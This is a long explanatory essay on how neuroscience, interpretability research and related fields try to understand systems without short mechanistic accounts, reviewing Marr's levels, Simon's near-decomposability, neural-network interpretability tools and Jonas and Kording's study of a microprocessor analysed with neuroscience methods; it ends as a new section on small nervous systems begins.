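# What neuroscience, systems biology, climate science and economics show about understanding systems with no short mechanistic account

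## What a short mechanistic account is, and how a system can lack one

Scientists usually explain how something works by identifying its parts, finding out how each part affects the others, and showing how these effects combine to produce what the whole does. This works for clocks and hearts, but it has not worked for some other systems, even ones whose parts researchers know very well. Biologists have mapped the wiring of the roundworm's entire nervous system, and engineers can read every number in a large artificial neural network they have trained, yet nobody can explain in a page how either one produces most of its behaviour. Geneticists, climate scientists and economists face similar difficulties, but they have learned to predict, and sometimes to control, the systems they study. Their experience is relevant to current attempts to explain artificial neural networks, where nobody yet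 knows how much of the behaviour has a short explanation.

### Mechanisms and short accounts

Philosophers of science have argued over the definition of "mechanism" for about thirty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reviews several competing definitions and a minimal one that many philosophers now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. Under this definition, a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. The mechanism by which a clock keeps time, for example, includes the pendulum but not the paint on the dial. The parts must also be organised. A clock's timekeeping depends on how its parts engage with one another, unlike its weight, which is the sum of the weights of its parts.

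A mechanistic account describes how a system's parts and their interactions produce its behaviour. It can be any length, so a catalogue of every part and every interaction would qualify, even if no one could read it in a lifetime. A compact mechanistic account, or short account, is one that is short enough for a person to hold in mind and use.

Kolmogorov complexity measures shortness in computer science as the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) builds on this idea by treating reverse engineering as faithful summary, so that the degree of understanding depends on how far one can compress the description without making it false. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar standard to neural networks, but notes that the usual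 complexity measures assume unlimited computing capacity, which people don't have. A person could memorise a ten-line program and still be unable to work out its output if it takes a billion steps to run, so an account has to be usable as well as short.

### Five achievements called understanding

People who claim to understand a system may mean that they can do any of five things: *predict* its behaviour in conditions nobody has yet observed; *simulate* it by running a copy of its parts and letting the behaviour emerge; *change* it and say beforehand what the change will do; *repair* it or replace a part with a working substitute; or *explain* it briefly to another person. The last of these requires a short account.

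Researchers often have one of these achievements without the others. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up does not prevent it. Anaesthetists have put patients to sleep since the 1840s without an agreed account of how the drugs abolish consciousness. Gurushankar and Grover mention cochlear implants, which aim to reproduce the input and output of a damaged part of the nervous system. An engineer can pursue that aim with a good description of what the part computes but very little idea of how. Gurushankar and Grover also repeat an observation by the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli that researchers can simulate an artificial neural network completely, yet most would admit that they do not understand it.

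Gurushankar and Grover's own definition combines two of the five. Whoever claims to have reverse engineered a circuit must be able to find the smallest set of interventions that produces some desired behaviour, working from a description with a limited number of bits. The limit on bits rules out storing a full simulation and trying every change in turn, and requiring the smallest set rules out replacing the whole circuit. They prove that no algorithm can meet this standard for every possible system, though they meet it themselves for several toy circuits. The proof leaves open what researchers can achieve with a particular brain or network.

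### A clock, a gas and a lookup table

In a pendulum clock, a falling weight pulls on a train of gears. A toothed wheel with a rocking catch, called the escapement, lets the train advance by one tooth for each full swing of the pendulum and gives the pendulum a small push. A pendulum of fixed length takes nearly the same time for every swing, so the gears turn at a steady rate, and the ratios of their teeth convert that rate into hours and minutes. The time for a full swing is about 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, or about two seconds for a length of one metre. A reader can use this one-paragraph account to simulate or repair the clock, and to work out that it will lose time in summer, when a metal pendulum rod expands, and that lengthening the pendulum by 1 per cent will make it lose about seven minutes a day.

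A litre of air at room temperature contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Nobody could use a description of every molecule's path, and nobody needs one to relate the air's pressure p, volume V and temperature T. In a thin gas, these obey the law pV = nRT, where n measures the amount of gas and R is a constant. Halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure. This description is coarse-grained, meaning that it uses a few summary quantities and ignores the state of individual parts. In his book *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr used this example, noting that physicists describe a gas at its own level and then try to show that this description agrees in principle with the molecular one. The gas law is shorter because it leaves out detail, so it can't be used to predict where a particular molecule will be a second from now.

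For the lookup table, imagine twenty switches and a lamp. The switches have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, and for each one somebody has tossed a coin to decide whether the lamp will light. Recording the tosses takes one bit per setting, or 128 kilobytes, which is less than an ordinary photograph. Fewer than one such table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself, because there are 2ⁿ possible tables of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that short. Herbert Simon made the same point in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where he wrote that a structure without redundancy "is its own simplest description". His example of redundancy was a square of 64 letters with repeating blocks, which he rewrote in 35 symbols by naming the blocks.

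Anyone who has the whole table can simulate the device perfectly, change its response to one setting without affecting the others, or restore a damaged entry from a copy. But someone who has seen nine tenths of the entries can only guess at the rest, and there is nothing to explain beyond the list itself. Coarse-graining does not help either, because knowing that the lamp lights for about half the settings does not help predict whether it lights for a particular one.

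The statement that a system has no short account can therefore mean three things. It is true of the gas only at the level of molecules, because the gas has an account that is *short only at a higher level*. It is true of the random table without qualification, because there is *none without loss*, and the shorter the description, the more entries it must get wrong. Often, however, we can say only that there is *no short account found yet*. The first 1,048,576 binary digits of π, for example, pass the usual statistical tests for coin tosses, although a program of a few lines generates all of them. If someone had filled the table with these digits, a researcher who had only the entries would probably conclude that the table was random. No general procedure can compute the length of an object's shortest description, so a long failure to find a short one is evidence that none exists, but does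 not prove it.

### Levels and modules

Marr also devised the best-known scheme for separating kinds of explanation, and it applies to any system that processes information. His example is a supermarket cash register. The *problem* level covers what the register computes and why. The register adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or paid for in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The *algorithm* level covers how the register represents numbers and the steps it uses to combine them, for instance adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The *physical implementation* level covers what carries out the steps, which may be a child with a pencil or a machine with transistors, even when the algorithm is the same.

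Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, earlier listed four levels, with a separate one for mechanisms such as adders and memories. In both versions the levels constrain each other only loosely. For example, a computer with fast digital memory and a bench with a laser and photographic plates can both compute a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, but they use quite different algorithms. Marr thought the problem level was the most important and the most neglected. Studying perception through neurons alone, he wrote, is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers", because feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

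The random lookup table is an odd case under this scheme because its algorithm (find the row, read the bit) and hardware are trivial, but the function it computes has no short description. With brains and trained networks, researchers can often state the task and inspect the hardware, but they do not know the algorithm.

A higher-level description works when the detail inside a part hardly matters outside it. Herbert Simon found that this holds in systems he called nearly decomposable, where interactions within modules are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room nearly agree, though the rooms still differ, and after a few days the whole building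 is at almost one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run and affects the others only through its average temperature in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough. Grouping parts this way can greatly reduce the number of interactions to consider. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, any of which might interact. If the parts form a hundred modules of ten, and only the modules' totals matter outside, there are just 4,500 pairs within modules and 4,950 pairs of modules to consider.

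Few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, and Simon offered a reason why so many natural ones are. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and each has to put his work down whenever the telephone rings. One makes stable subassemblies of about ten pieces, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that the second man needs about four thousand times as long per watch. He argued that evolution likewise favours forms that can be assembled from stable pieces. But he also allowed that complex systems without such a structure may exist and escape our understanding, in which case the modular systems in textbooks are a biased sample. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's essay, considered near-decomposability a little optimistic, because real systems have connections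 that cut across the modules. These connections are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way.

### Neural networks and the tools for explaining them

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of simple steps. Each unit, or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output then goes to units in the next layer. The weights, also called parameters, start out random. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures its error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

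θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the error, ∇L for the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. A large language model is a network with billions of weights or more, trained this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. No engineer chooses the individual weights, so the finished network needs explaining even though people built it. The procedure also does not guarantee weak links between modules.

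Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about this process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value. They see its complexity as the obstacle. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include succinctness in their definition of the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, so a full simulation, which anyone with the weights already has, would not count as success.

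Early work looked at single neurons, and some do respond to one recognisable thing. Many respond to several unrelated things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the usual hypothesis about this, called superposition: the network spreads each item over many neurons as a pattern of activity, and the patterns overlap so little that a layer can hold more of them than it has neurons. A *feature* is such a pattern, which researchers take to stand for something, such as a place or a grammatical role. (The word sometimes also means the place or role itself, a confusion that Williams and colleagues want the field to drop.)

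To find features, researchers often train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They then label each feature according to the inputs that activate it. This is one of the possible ways to divide up the activity. Hu and colleagues report that individual features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder, even where the broader subspaces that the features occupy stay the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition, since biologists also divide organisms differently for different purposes.

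A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. They test such claims by *ablation*, which means disabling a part to see what changes; neuroscientists call this a lesion when it is done to a brain. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a clear example from the type of network that underlies current language models. For each of sixteen prompts in the style of simple children's stories, it searched for a small group of neurons that could produce the predicted next word on its own. In the median case, 12 neurons recovered at least 95 per cent of the word's original probability. Removing a group of 20 neurons found this way cut the probability to a median of 12 per cent of its original value, whereas removing 11 random neurons in one test changed it by about 0.2 per cent. On some prompts, much of the probability survived the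 circuit's removal, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word. Each circuit also covers only one word after one prompt, which is far from an account of how the model continues stories.

Another limit of ablation is that it can show that a part matters without showing what the part does, because the rest of the system reacts to the damage. Hu and colleagues note that a zebra finch's singing fails at once when experimenters silence a certain song area in its brain, but recovers after permanent damage to that area. In language models, later components can partly make up for an ablated one, to a degree that varies with the input.

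How useful these tools are depends on what kind of system a large network is. Researchers who search for circuits are betting that it resembles the clock, at least in places. If so, an inspector could find the parts responsible for a dangerous behaviour and predict what the model would do in untested situations. Jamie Simon and colleagues are working on a theory closer to that of a gas, with laws for aggregate quantities such as a network's average error. They call this the physics of deep learning and compare mechanistic interpretability to biology. The approach has had practical successes. For example, with the right scaling rule, engineers can choose the step size η on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a much wider one. But a law for the average error does not predict how a model will answer a given question, and Simon and colleagues say that most aggregate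 quantities follow no simple law.

A language model can resemble the lookup table because it also reproduces many facts, such as birth dates, that nobody can derive from one another. Its weights must hold these facts as something like a list. Some critics go further and argue that no one can explain a terabyte-sized model in a paragraph. Where a network resembles the table, inspectors have little choice but to test it entry by entry. A mechanism is always a mechanism for a particular phenomenon, so the same network may resemble the clock in one behaviour and the table in another.

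## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

When researchers fail to find a short account of a brain, their methods may be at fault, or there may be no short account to find. They can at least test the methods on a system that people already understand. The molecular biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested this for his own field with a story about a radio. Fifteen years later, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor.

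### Lazebnik's radio

In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) described research on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, and more than 23,000 had appeared on a single protein, the tumour suppressor p53. Yet they seemed to understand less as they collected more facts. A schoolteacher had once advised Lazebnik to test a method on a problem with a known solution, so he picked a broken transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. It had about a hundred components, which is roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

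He then imagined biologists trying to repair it. They would buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. They would pull out parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios from close range and look for the damage that stopped the music. A lucky researcher would find a wire whose loss silences the radio, and would then find that the wire leads to a long extendable metal object, which the field would name the Most Important Component. A rival would discover that some radios need a graphite object instead. After years of controversy somebody would find the switch that decides which of the two a radio needs. (Readers who know radios will probably recognise two aerials and a waveband switch.)

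By the end, the biologists would have a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. With it they could replace a burnt-out part, but they could not fix a radio whose adjustable components were out of tune, because a mistuned part looks the same as a good one and has the same connections. Lazebnik blamed the language of biology for this. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the quantities that matter, such as capacitance, so another engineer can spot an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it will do. Nobody can calculate much from a diagram of proteins joined by arrows. Lazebnik also rejected the defence that cells are too complex for engineering methods, arguing that an approach that works badly on a system as simple as a radio is unlikely to work better on a more complicated one.

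Lazebnik's argument is good, but he made up the biologists' results. Joshua Brown did the same for neuroscientists in a 2014 sequel, which Krauss and Schilling (2020) retell in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*. In Brown's story, neuroscientists examine an alien computer. One finds that the disk controller's voltage rises whenever the disk is in use, another maps the regions that become active in each task, and a third finds units with characteristic responses to particular inputs. All their findings are correct, but it is doubtful that any of them knows how the computer works.

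### The chip and its known account

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, actually applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Their motive was practical. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in which neuroscientists can't test their methods for analysing very large recordings until they have the recordings, and can't tell whether the recordings will be useful until they have tested the methods. A chip avoids this problem because it supplies unlimited data and people already know how it works.

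Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari games console had an almost identical version. A group of enthusiasts, the Visual6502 team, had already reconstructed the chip from physical specimens. The team dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through light microscopes (72 images, 342 megapixels in all), and traced the metal and silicon regions partly by software and partly by hand. They identified 3,510 transistors and all the connections among them. Jonas and Kording call the result the chip's connectome, neuroscientists' word for a complete wiring map. Another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage by default, did not show up in the photographs, so the Visual6502 team inferred them from the circuit's layout.

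A transistor's response to its inputs is known and always the same, so the wiring map was enough to simulate the chip exactly, down to the voltage on every wire. The simulation runs at 1,000 clock cycles per second, around a thousandth of the original's speed, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording tried four games and used the three that reliably produced pictures (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each game, or more than 250 frames. Nobody played, because the simulator was too slow and the team had not yet reconstructed the joystick hardware, so the recordings show a machine starting up.

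Students of computer architecture learn how such a chip works in an introductory course. The chip repeatedly fetches the next instruction from memory and carries it out. A *decoder* turns the instruction into electrical signals, which switch on the parts needed to execute it. *Registers* hold one byte each. On the 6502 they include the accumulator, which receives the results of arithmetic, and three others named X, Y and S. For an add instruction, the signals connect the right registers to the arithmetic logic unit, which adds the two numbers. A few status bits record facts about the result, such as whether it was zero. A later instruction may copy the result back to memory.

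To see how the arithmetic unit adds, a student can look one level down, at its chain of one-bit adders. Each adder takes one bit from each number and the carry from the previous column. It outputs a sum bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and a new carry, which is 1 if at least two of them are. Adding 1 and 1 with no carry thus gives a sum bit of 0 and a carry of 1. The adders consist of gates such as NAND, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. On a chip of this type, a NAND gate has two transistors in series between the output wire and ground. Each conducts when its input is 1, so the wire drops to 0 only if both conduct.

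This account, which is the ground truth for the exercise, is short because a person can forget each level while thinking about the next one up. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods of neuroscience would at least lead towards registers, adders and the instruction cycle, though they did not expect the methods to reproduce the whole account.

### Wiring and lesions

For the wiring they used a method that they had already published. Jonas and Kording (2014), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, assume that every cell belongs to one of an unknown number of hidden types, and that the probability p of a connection between two cells depends only on their types and the distance d between them. Apart from an upper and a lower limit, the probability is

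p = 1 / (1 + exp((d − μ)/λ))

where μ is the distance at which it has fallen to a half for that pair of types, and λ sets how gradually it falls. A program then searches for the grouping of cells that makes the observed wiring most probable. On 950 cells from a mouse's retina, its groups agreed moderately well with those that anatomists had drawn up by hand.

Jonas and Kording applied the method to the region of the chip that contains the X, Y and S registers. One resulting group held the clocked transistors, which store bits. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another group controlled whether the registers read from or write to a shared set of wires, the data bus. A chip designer would recognise these roles, and in 2014 Jonas and Kording announced that their method "automatically discovers the structure of a microprocessor". In 2017 they reprinted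 the result, called it "superficially impressive" and wrote that it left them nowhere near an understanding of the processor. Both descriptions are fair, because the method sorted the parts by role but didn't show that inverters and clocked transistors together form a register, or what a chip needs registers for. Jonas and Kording had also found the right region themselves, by looking at the chip.

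Jonas and Kording clustered the wiring of only one region with one method, so their experiment does not establish that complete connectivity fails to reveal a chip's computation. People still cite it as evidence of what wiring maps can't do, and *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws that broader conclusion from it. Jonas and Kording insist that connectomics is not useless, and the complete map did make an exact simulation possible. But nobody had a way to get from the map to a description of the chip in modules.

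A brain's wiring map would not even be enough for the simulation, because researchers generally don't know what each neuron computes from its inputs. Gurushankar and Grover show why this matters with a hypothetical case based on the brain's reward system. One region contains a "hotspot" with activity H and a "coldspot" with activity C, and sends signals to two other regions. Suppose a doctor wants to bring both signals to 80 per cent of H. If both signals equal H − C, setting C to 0.2H at the coldspot's common source is enough. If one signal equals H/C instead, it needs C = 1.25 while the other still needs C = 0.2H, so the doctor has to intervene in two places. In both versions the hotspot raises the signals and the coldspot lowers them, so the doctor could not choose the right treatment from a map that shows only which connections excite and which inhibit.

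To imitate brain lesions, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. They forced a transistor's input high, which left it permanently on, started each game, and checked whether the system got as far as drawing the first frame. If it did not, they counted that game as lost. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped just one. That leaves 1,564 without effect. (The caption to their figure gives 1,565, which would bring the total to 3,511, one too many.)

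Jonas and Kording call the finding that 186 transistors were each vital to a single game "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. The finding might lead someone to speak of Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. But a transistor may matter to only one of the three games if, for instance, it serves an instruction that happens to occur only in that game's opening code. A fourth game with the same instruction would then also fail without that transistor.

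The counts also depend on the kind of lesion. In the NAND gate described above, a transistor stuck on turns the gate into an inverter for the other input, so the chip runs with a faulty gate rather than a missing one. The criterion for harm was also coarse, because a fault that appeared only after the first frame counted as harmless.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, took the experiment as a warning against disabling parts one at a time, and looked for a better method. They evolved a very small network to play Space Invaders, with twelve inputs that summarise two successive frames and six possible actions. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. The single connection whose loss did the most damage ran from neuron 0 back to itself. But when they silenced neuron 0 and all eleven of its connections,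 including that one, the score hardly changed.

They then disabled parts in many combinations and estimated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing up a joint result fairly. The value of part i is the average, over random orderings of the parts, of

score(S with i) − score(S)

where S is the set of parts that come before i in the ordering and everything outside the set is disabled. The values of all the parts add up to the score of the intact network. By this measure neuron 0 was the most important neuron of all. They also found a handful of pairs in which a second lesion repaired the harm done by the first.

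Single lesions may well have given misleading results for some of the chip's transistors in the same way. Checking every pair would take 6,158,295 double lesions per game, though sampling could reduce that number. But a Shapley value measures only how much a part contributes, so even a perfect ranking of 3,510 transistors by importance would not show that some of them add numbers.

### Tuning, correlations and rhythms

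Neuroscientists often characterise a cell by its *tuning curve*, a plot of how strongly it responds as some property of the world changes. Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, the counterpart of a nerve impulse. For Space Invaders, the game that used its few brightness levels most evenly, they plotted each transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors showed strong tuning, some with one clear peak and some with more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording know from the chip's design that none of the five shown in the paper is directly related to pixel brightness, and they suspect that the tuning comes from differences between stages of the game. If a program does more of some operation while drawing a bright part of the screen, every transistor involved in that operation will seem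 tuned to brightness.

Jonas and Kording next looked at how transistors fire together. They randomly chose 64 transistors with close to average activity and recorded which of them spiked in each short time window during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Each such pattern is called a *spike word*. A model that treated the transistors as independent, built by shuffling the data, badly mispredicted how many would spike at once, even though most pairs showed very weak correlation or none.

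The two findings fit together because small correlations add up. For N units with the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the total number of spikes is

Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 64 units, an average correlation of 0.05 makes the variance of their summed activity about four times as large as it would be if the units were independent. Neuroscientists had also found weak correlations between pairs of real neurons and strong correlations across groups, and many hoped to learn from this pattern how neurons interact. But transistors, which interact in a very simple way, produce nearly the same statistics, so one can infer little from the statistics about the kind of interaction that produced them.

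A *local field potential* is the summed electrical activity of all the cells near an electrode. To imitate one, Jonas and Kording added up the switching of nearby transistors in several regions of the chip during Donkey Kong, gave closer transistors more weight, and smoothed the result. The traces looked much like brain recordings. Different regions had different rhythms, and power fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Some neuroscientists read a power law in brain signals as a sign of *self-organised criticality*, meaning that the system keeps itself at the border between order and disorder. Others think the rhythms carry messages between regions.

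Neither interpretation fits the chip, because its rhythms are by-products of whatever the program is repeating at the time. Jonas and Kording had expected a clock-driven machine to show much more sharply peaked frequencies. Researchers often attribute the rich mix of frequencies in a brain to its variety of cells and chemical signals, but the chip produces a similarly rich mix with a single kind of component.

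### Influence between regions, and shared components

*Granger causality* is a statistical method for finding out which signals influence which. To test whether X influences Y, one first predicts Y from its own past, and then from its own past and the past of X:

Yₜ = Σ aₖYₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

Yₜ = Σ a′ₖYₜ₋ₖ + Σ bₖXₜ₋ₖ + e′ₜ

If the errors e′ are reliably smaller than the errors e, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. The conditional version also accounts for the past of the other recorded signals. Jonas and Kording applied this version to their imitation field potentials from five regions of the chip: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, the registers and the accumulator. They used 100 one-millisecond stretches for each game and 20 past time steps for each prediction.

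The method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator and that the decoder affects the status bits. It also found an influence between the two parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, although they work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's real influence on the registers. Someone without the chip's design could not have told the true influences from the false ones. Even a fully correct diagram would have shown only coarsely which regions affect which, and not what passes between them.

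The last analysis used *non-negative matrix factorization* on all 3,510 transistors at once. This method approximates a large table of activity as the product of two much smaller tables, with no negative numbers in either. One small table lists how strongly each transistor takes part in each of a few components, and the other lists how active each component is at each moment. With six components and 100,000 time steps, the method replaces 351 million numbers with about 621,000. Jonas and Kording then compared the six components with 25 signals of known purpose inside the chip.

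This gave the study's most successful results. Two of the components each followed one of the two opposite phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. The chip can't work without these signals. Jonas and Kording note that if similar components turned up in a brain, neuroscientists would usually conclude that those variables matter to the brain. But the clock only determines when things happen, and the read-write signal only determines which way data move, so neither reveals what the chip does to the data.

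The success also depended partly on prior knowledge. Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they displayed the particularly clear matches among the 150 possible pairings of a component with a signal. Researchers studying a brain have no list of 25 labelled signals to compare the components with. Jonas and Kording add that they recorded only a few games starting up, so much of what the chip can do never appeared in the data. They also say that a method which only adds components together will miss nonlinear relations and levels of organisation.

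### What failure on a known system proves

The chip has a short mechanistic account, but seven standard analyses did not lead Jonas and Kording to it. A brain region may therefore have a short account even if the same analyses yield only tuned cells, rhythms and essential parts. The experiment gives no reason to think that it does, because Jonas and Kording did not compare the chip with a system that lacks a short account. If a large random lookup table, built in hardware and run by a clock, also produced tuned parts and broad rhythms, these findings would not help determine whether a system has a short account.

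Neuroscientists have taken tuning as a sign of a cell's role, rhythms as a sign of communication, and a power law as a sign of criticality. The chip shows all three patterns without the things they are supposed to indicate. Those interpretations may still be correct for a brain, but neuroscientists need evidence besides the pattern to support them, even if brains and chips have little in common.

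Using games as the behaviours made the task harder than it looks. The rules of Donkey Kong are in a program of about four kilobytes on a cartridge. The transistors execute whatever program they receive, so the same ones produce Pitfall when the cartridge is changed. Studying the transistors alone therefore could not explain why a barrel rolls down a ramp, and a search for the transistors "for" one game was bound to produce meaningless categories. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, which asks whether examining a processor is the best way to infer the processes behind behaviour, treats the chip as a sobering case. The case is rather special, because the process in question was stored in a separate component. This only partly excuses the methods, since the chip does contain registers and adders, and the analyses did not identify those either.

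Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that when experimenters know a test's answer beforehand, a method may seem to have found that answer when their own knowledge helped produce it. In the chip study, researchers used prior knowledge to identify the register region and label the clock components, so even the partial successes probably overstate how well the methods work. Lindsay prefers to test the tools on trained artificial networks because they resemble brains more closely than a chip does, researchers can observe and alter every unit, and nobody knows their algorithms in advance.

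She would judge a method by whether it leads to a hypothesis that survives a new experiment, rather than by whether it recovers a known answer. The supposed Donkey Kong transistor would soon have failed such an experiment. Running a program that only adds numbers would have shown that the transistor was active there too, or that removing it made the sums wrong. Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive, and they did not use the results of one analysis to design the next. Their study is a fair test of papers that report tuning curves and stop there, but it probably underestimates what a long research programme could achieve with the same tools, because good laboratories follow up their findings.

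Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from processors to brains. Brains are analogue and noisy, they run far more slowly and do far more in parallel, a typical neuron has orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and evolution works differently from a design team. Converting transistor states into spikes may also have introduced artefacts. But they point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor where a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can manipulate it however they like. They see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

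Jonas and Kording propose several remedies. One is a cleaner experiment in which the chip performs the same arithmetic operation at every step, so that a lesion would show which parts that operation needs. Another is better data analysis, using methods that search explicitly for levels of organisation or compare several processors. Theory would also help, because someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can look for them. Krauss and Schilling put most weight on theory, and want researchers to build and test working models instead of collecting more data. But people knew about adders before they built the chip, whereas a researcher studying a brain or a trained network has to guess what kind of part to look for. Lindsay also warns that tests on hand-picked examples favour methods that find only the simple mechanisms people already expect.

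### Engineered layers

Several critics argue that the chip is the wrong kind of system. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that a damaged chip tends either to run or to crash, while damage to a brain usually changes behaviour more subtly. His example is Vladimirov and colleagues' 2018 study of young zebrafish, which try to hold their place in a stream. The experimenters moved a striped pattern beneath the fish to imitate flowing water, recorded nearly all the neurons, and destroyed small groups of them with a laser. Some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously, as expected. Another, in an area thought important for swimming, made them swim more often. Part of Benster's contrast arises because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a first frame appeared after they damaged the chip.

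Benster adds that Vladimirov and colleagues also stimulated small groups of neurons and observed the effects, which Jonas and Kording did not try on the chip. An experimenter who set the voltages on one transistor and watched its output would soon learn how it works. The same procedure would reveal the gates in a handful of transistors and an adder in a larger circuit. Combined with the wiring map, these results might lead to the engineer's account. This is a sensible plan for a chip, but it requires knowing where one module ends and the next begins. As Benster says, nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them.

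Petrucco, in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, attributes the problem to the way people build computers. Engineers deliberately design each layer of a computer separately and connect it to the next through a fixed interface, so that the internals of one layer make no difference to the others. The engineers who laid out the transistors were not thinking about the logic of video games, and the programmers who wrote the games could ignore the transistors. Correlating a transistor with the picture on the screen skips over several of these layers, so there is no reason to expect the correlation to explain much.

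Petrucco thinks brains have no such seals. Development and learning can only adjust neurons bit by bit while the animal goes on functioning, so they can't redesign the visual system from scratch and put it back behind the same interface. Training also changes an artificial network as a whole, in small steps. Petrucco thinks this gradual adjustment of the whole ties the inner parts more closely to the outside world. He lists what neuroscience has found with the methods that failed on the chip, including cells in human patients that respond to a particular actress, memories that experimenters can selectively erase in animals, and recordings that let them predict where an animal will go next. In language models, researchers have also found units they can interpret, and have changed the model's output in predictable ways by turning such units up or down.

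He offers this as a guess and asks whether anyone has argued it more rigorously. Cells that respond to one thing are weak evidence by themselves, since Jonas and Kording found tuned transistors as well. Erasing a memory or steering a model is stronger evidence, because an accidental correlation would not let an experimenter produce a chosen change in behaviour. He writes that researchers can find internal variables that track the world and can sometimes use them for control, but that their explanations of how a brain or a language model produces an outcome are less crisp than an explanation of how turning a key starts an engine.

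The sealed layers that make a transistor's activity uninformative about the game also keep the engineer's account short. If Petrucco is right, a trained network may be easier than a chip to read and steer at the level of its units but harder to summarise, because nobody built clean interfaces into it. However, a language model resembles the chip in that it performs very different tasks with the same weights, depending on the instructions in its prompt, much as the chip runs different cartridges. For such tasks, part of the explanation is in the prompt, and a search for the units "for" one task could go wrong in the same way as the search for the Donkey Kong transistor.

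## Small nervous systems with known wiring: roundworm, fruit fly and crab

Biologists also have wiring maps of a few small nervous systems. Unlike the 6502's map, these are not enough for an exact simulation, because they do not show how strongly one neuron affects another, and often do not show whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts a 2012 debate between the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon about how useful such maps could be. Seung expected a complete connectome to reveal much about how a brain perceives and remembers. Movshon replied that someone could know every connection and still not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into behaviour. Work on worms, flies and crabs partly supports both views.

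### The roundworm's wiring and its signals

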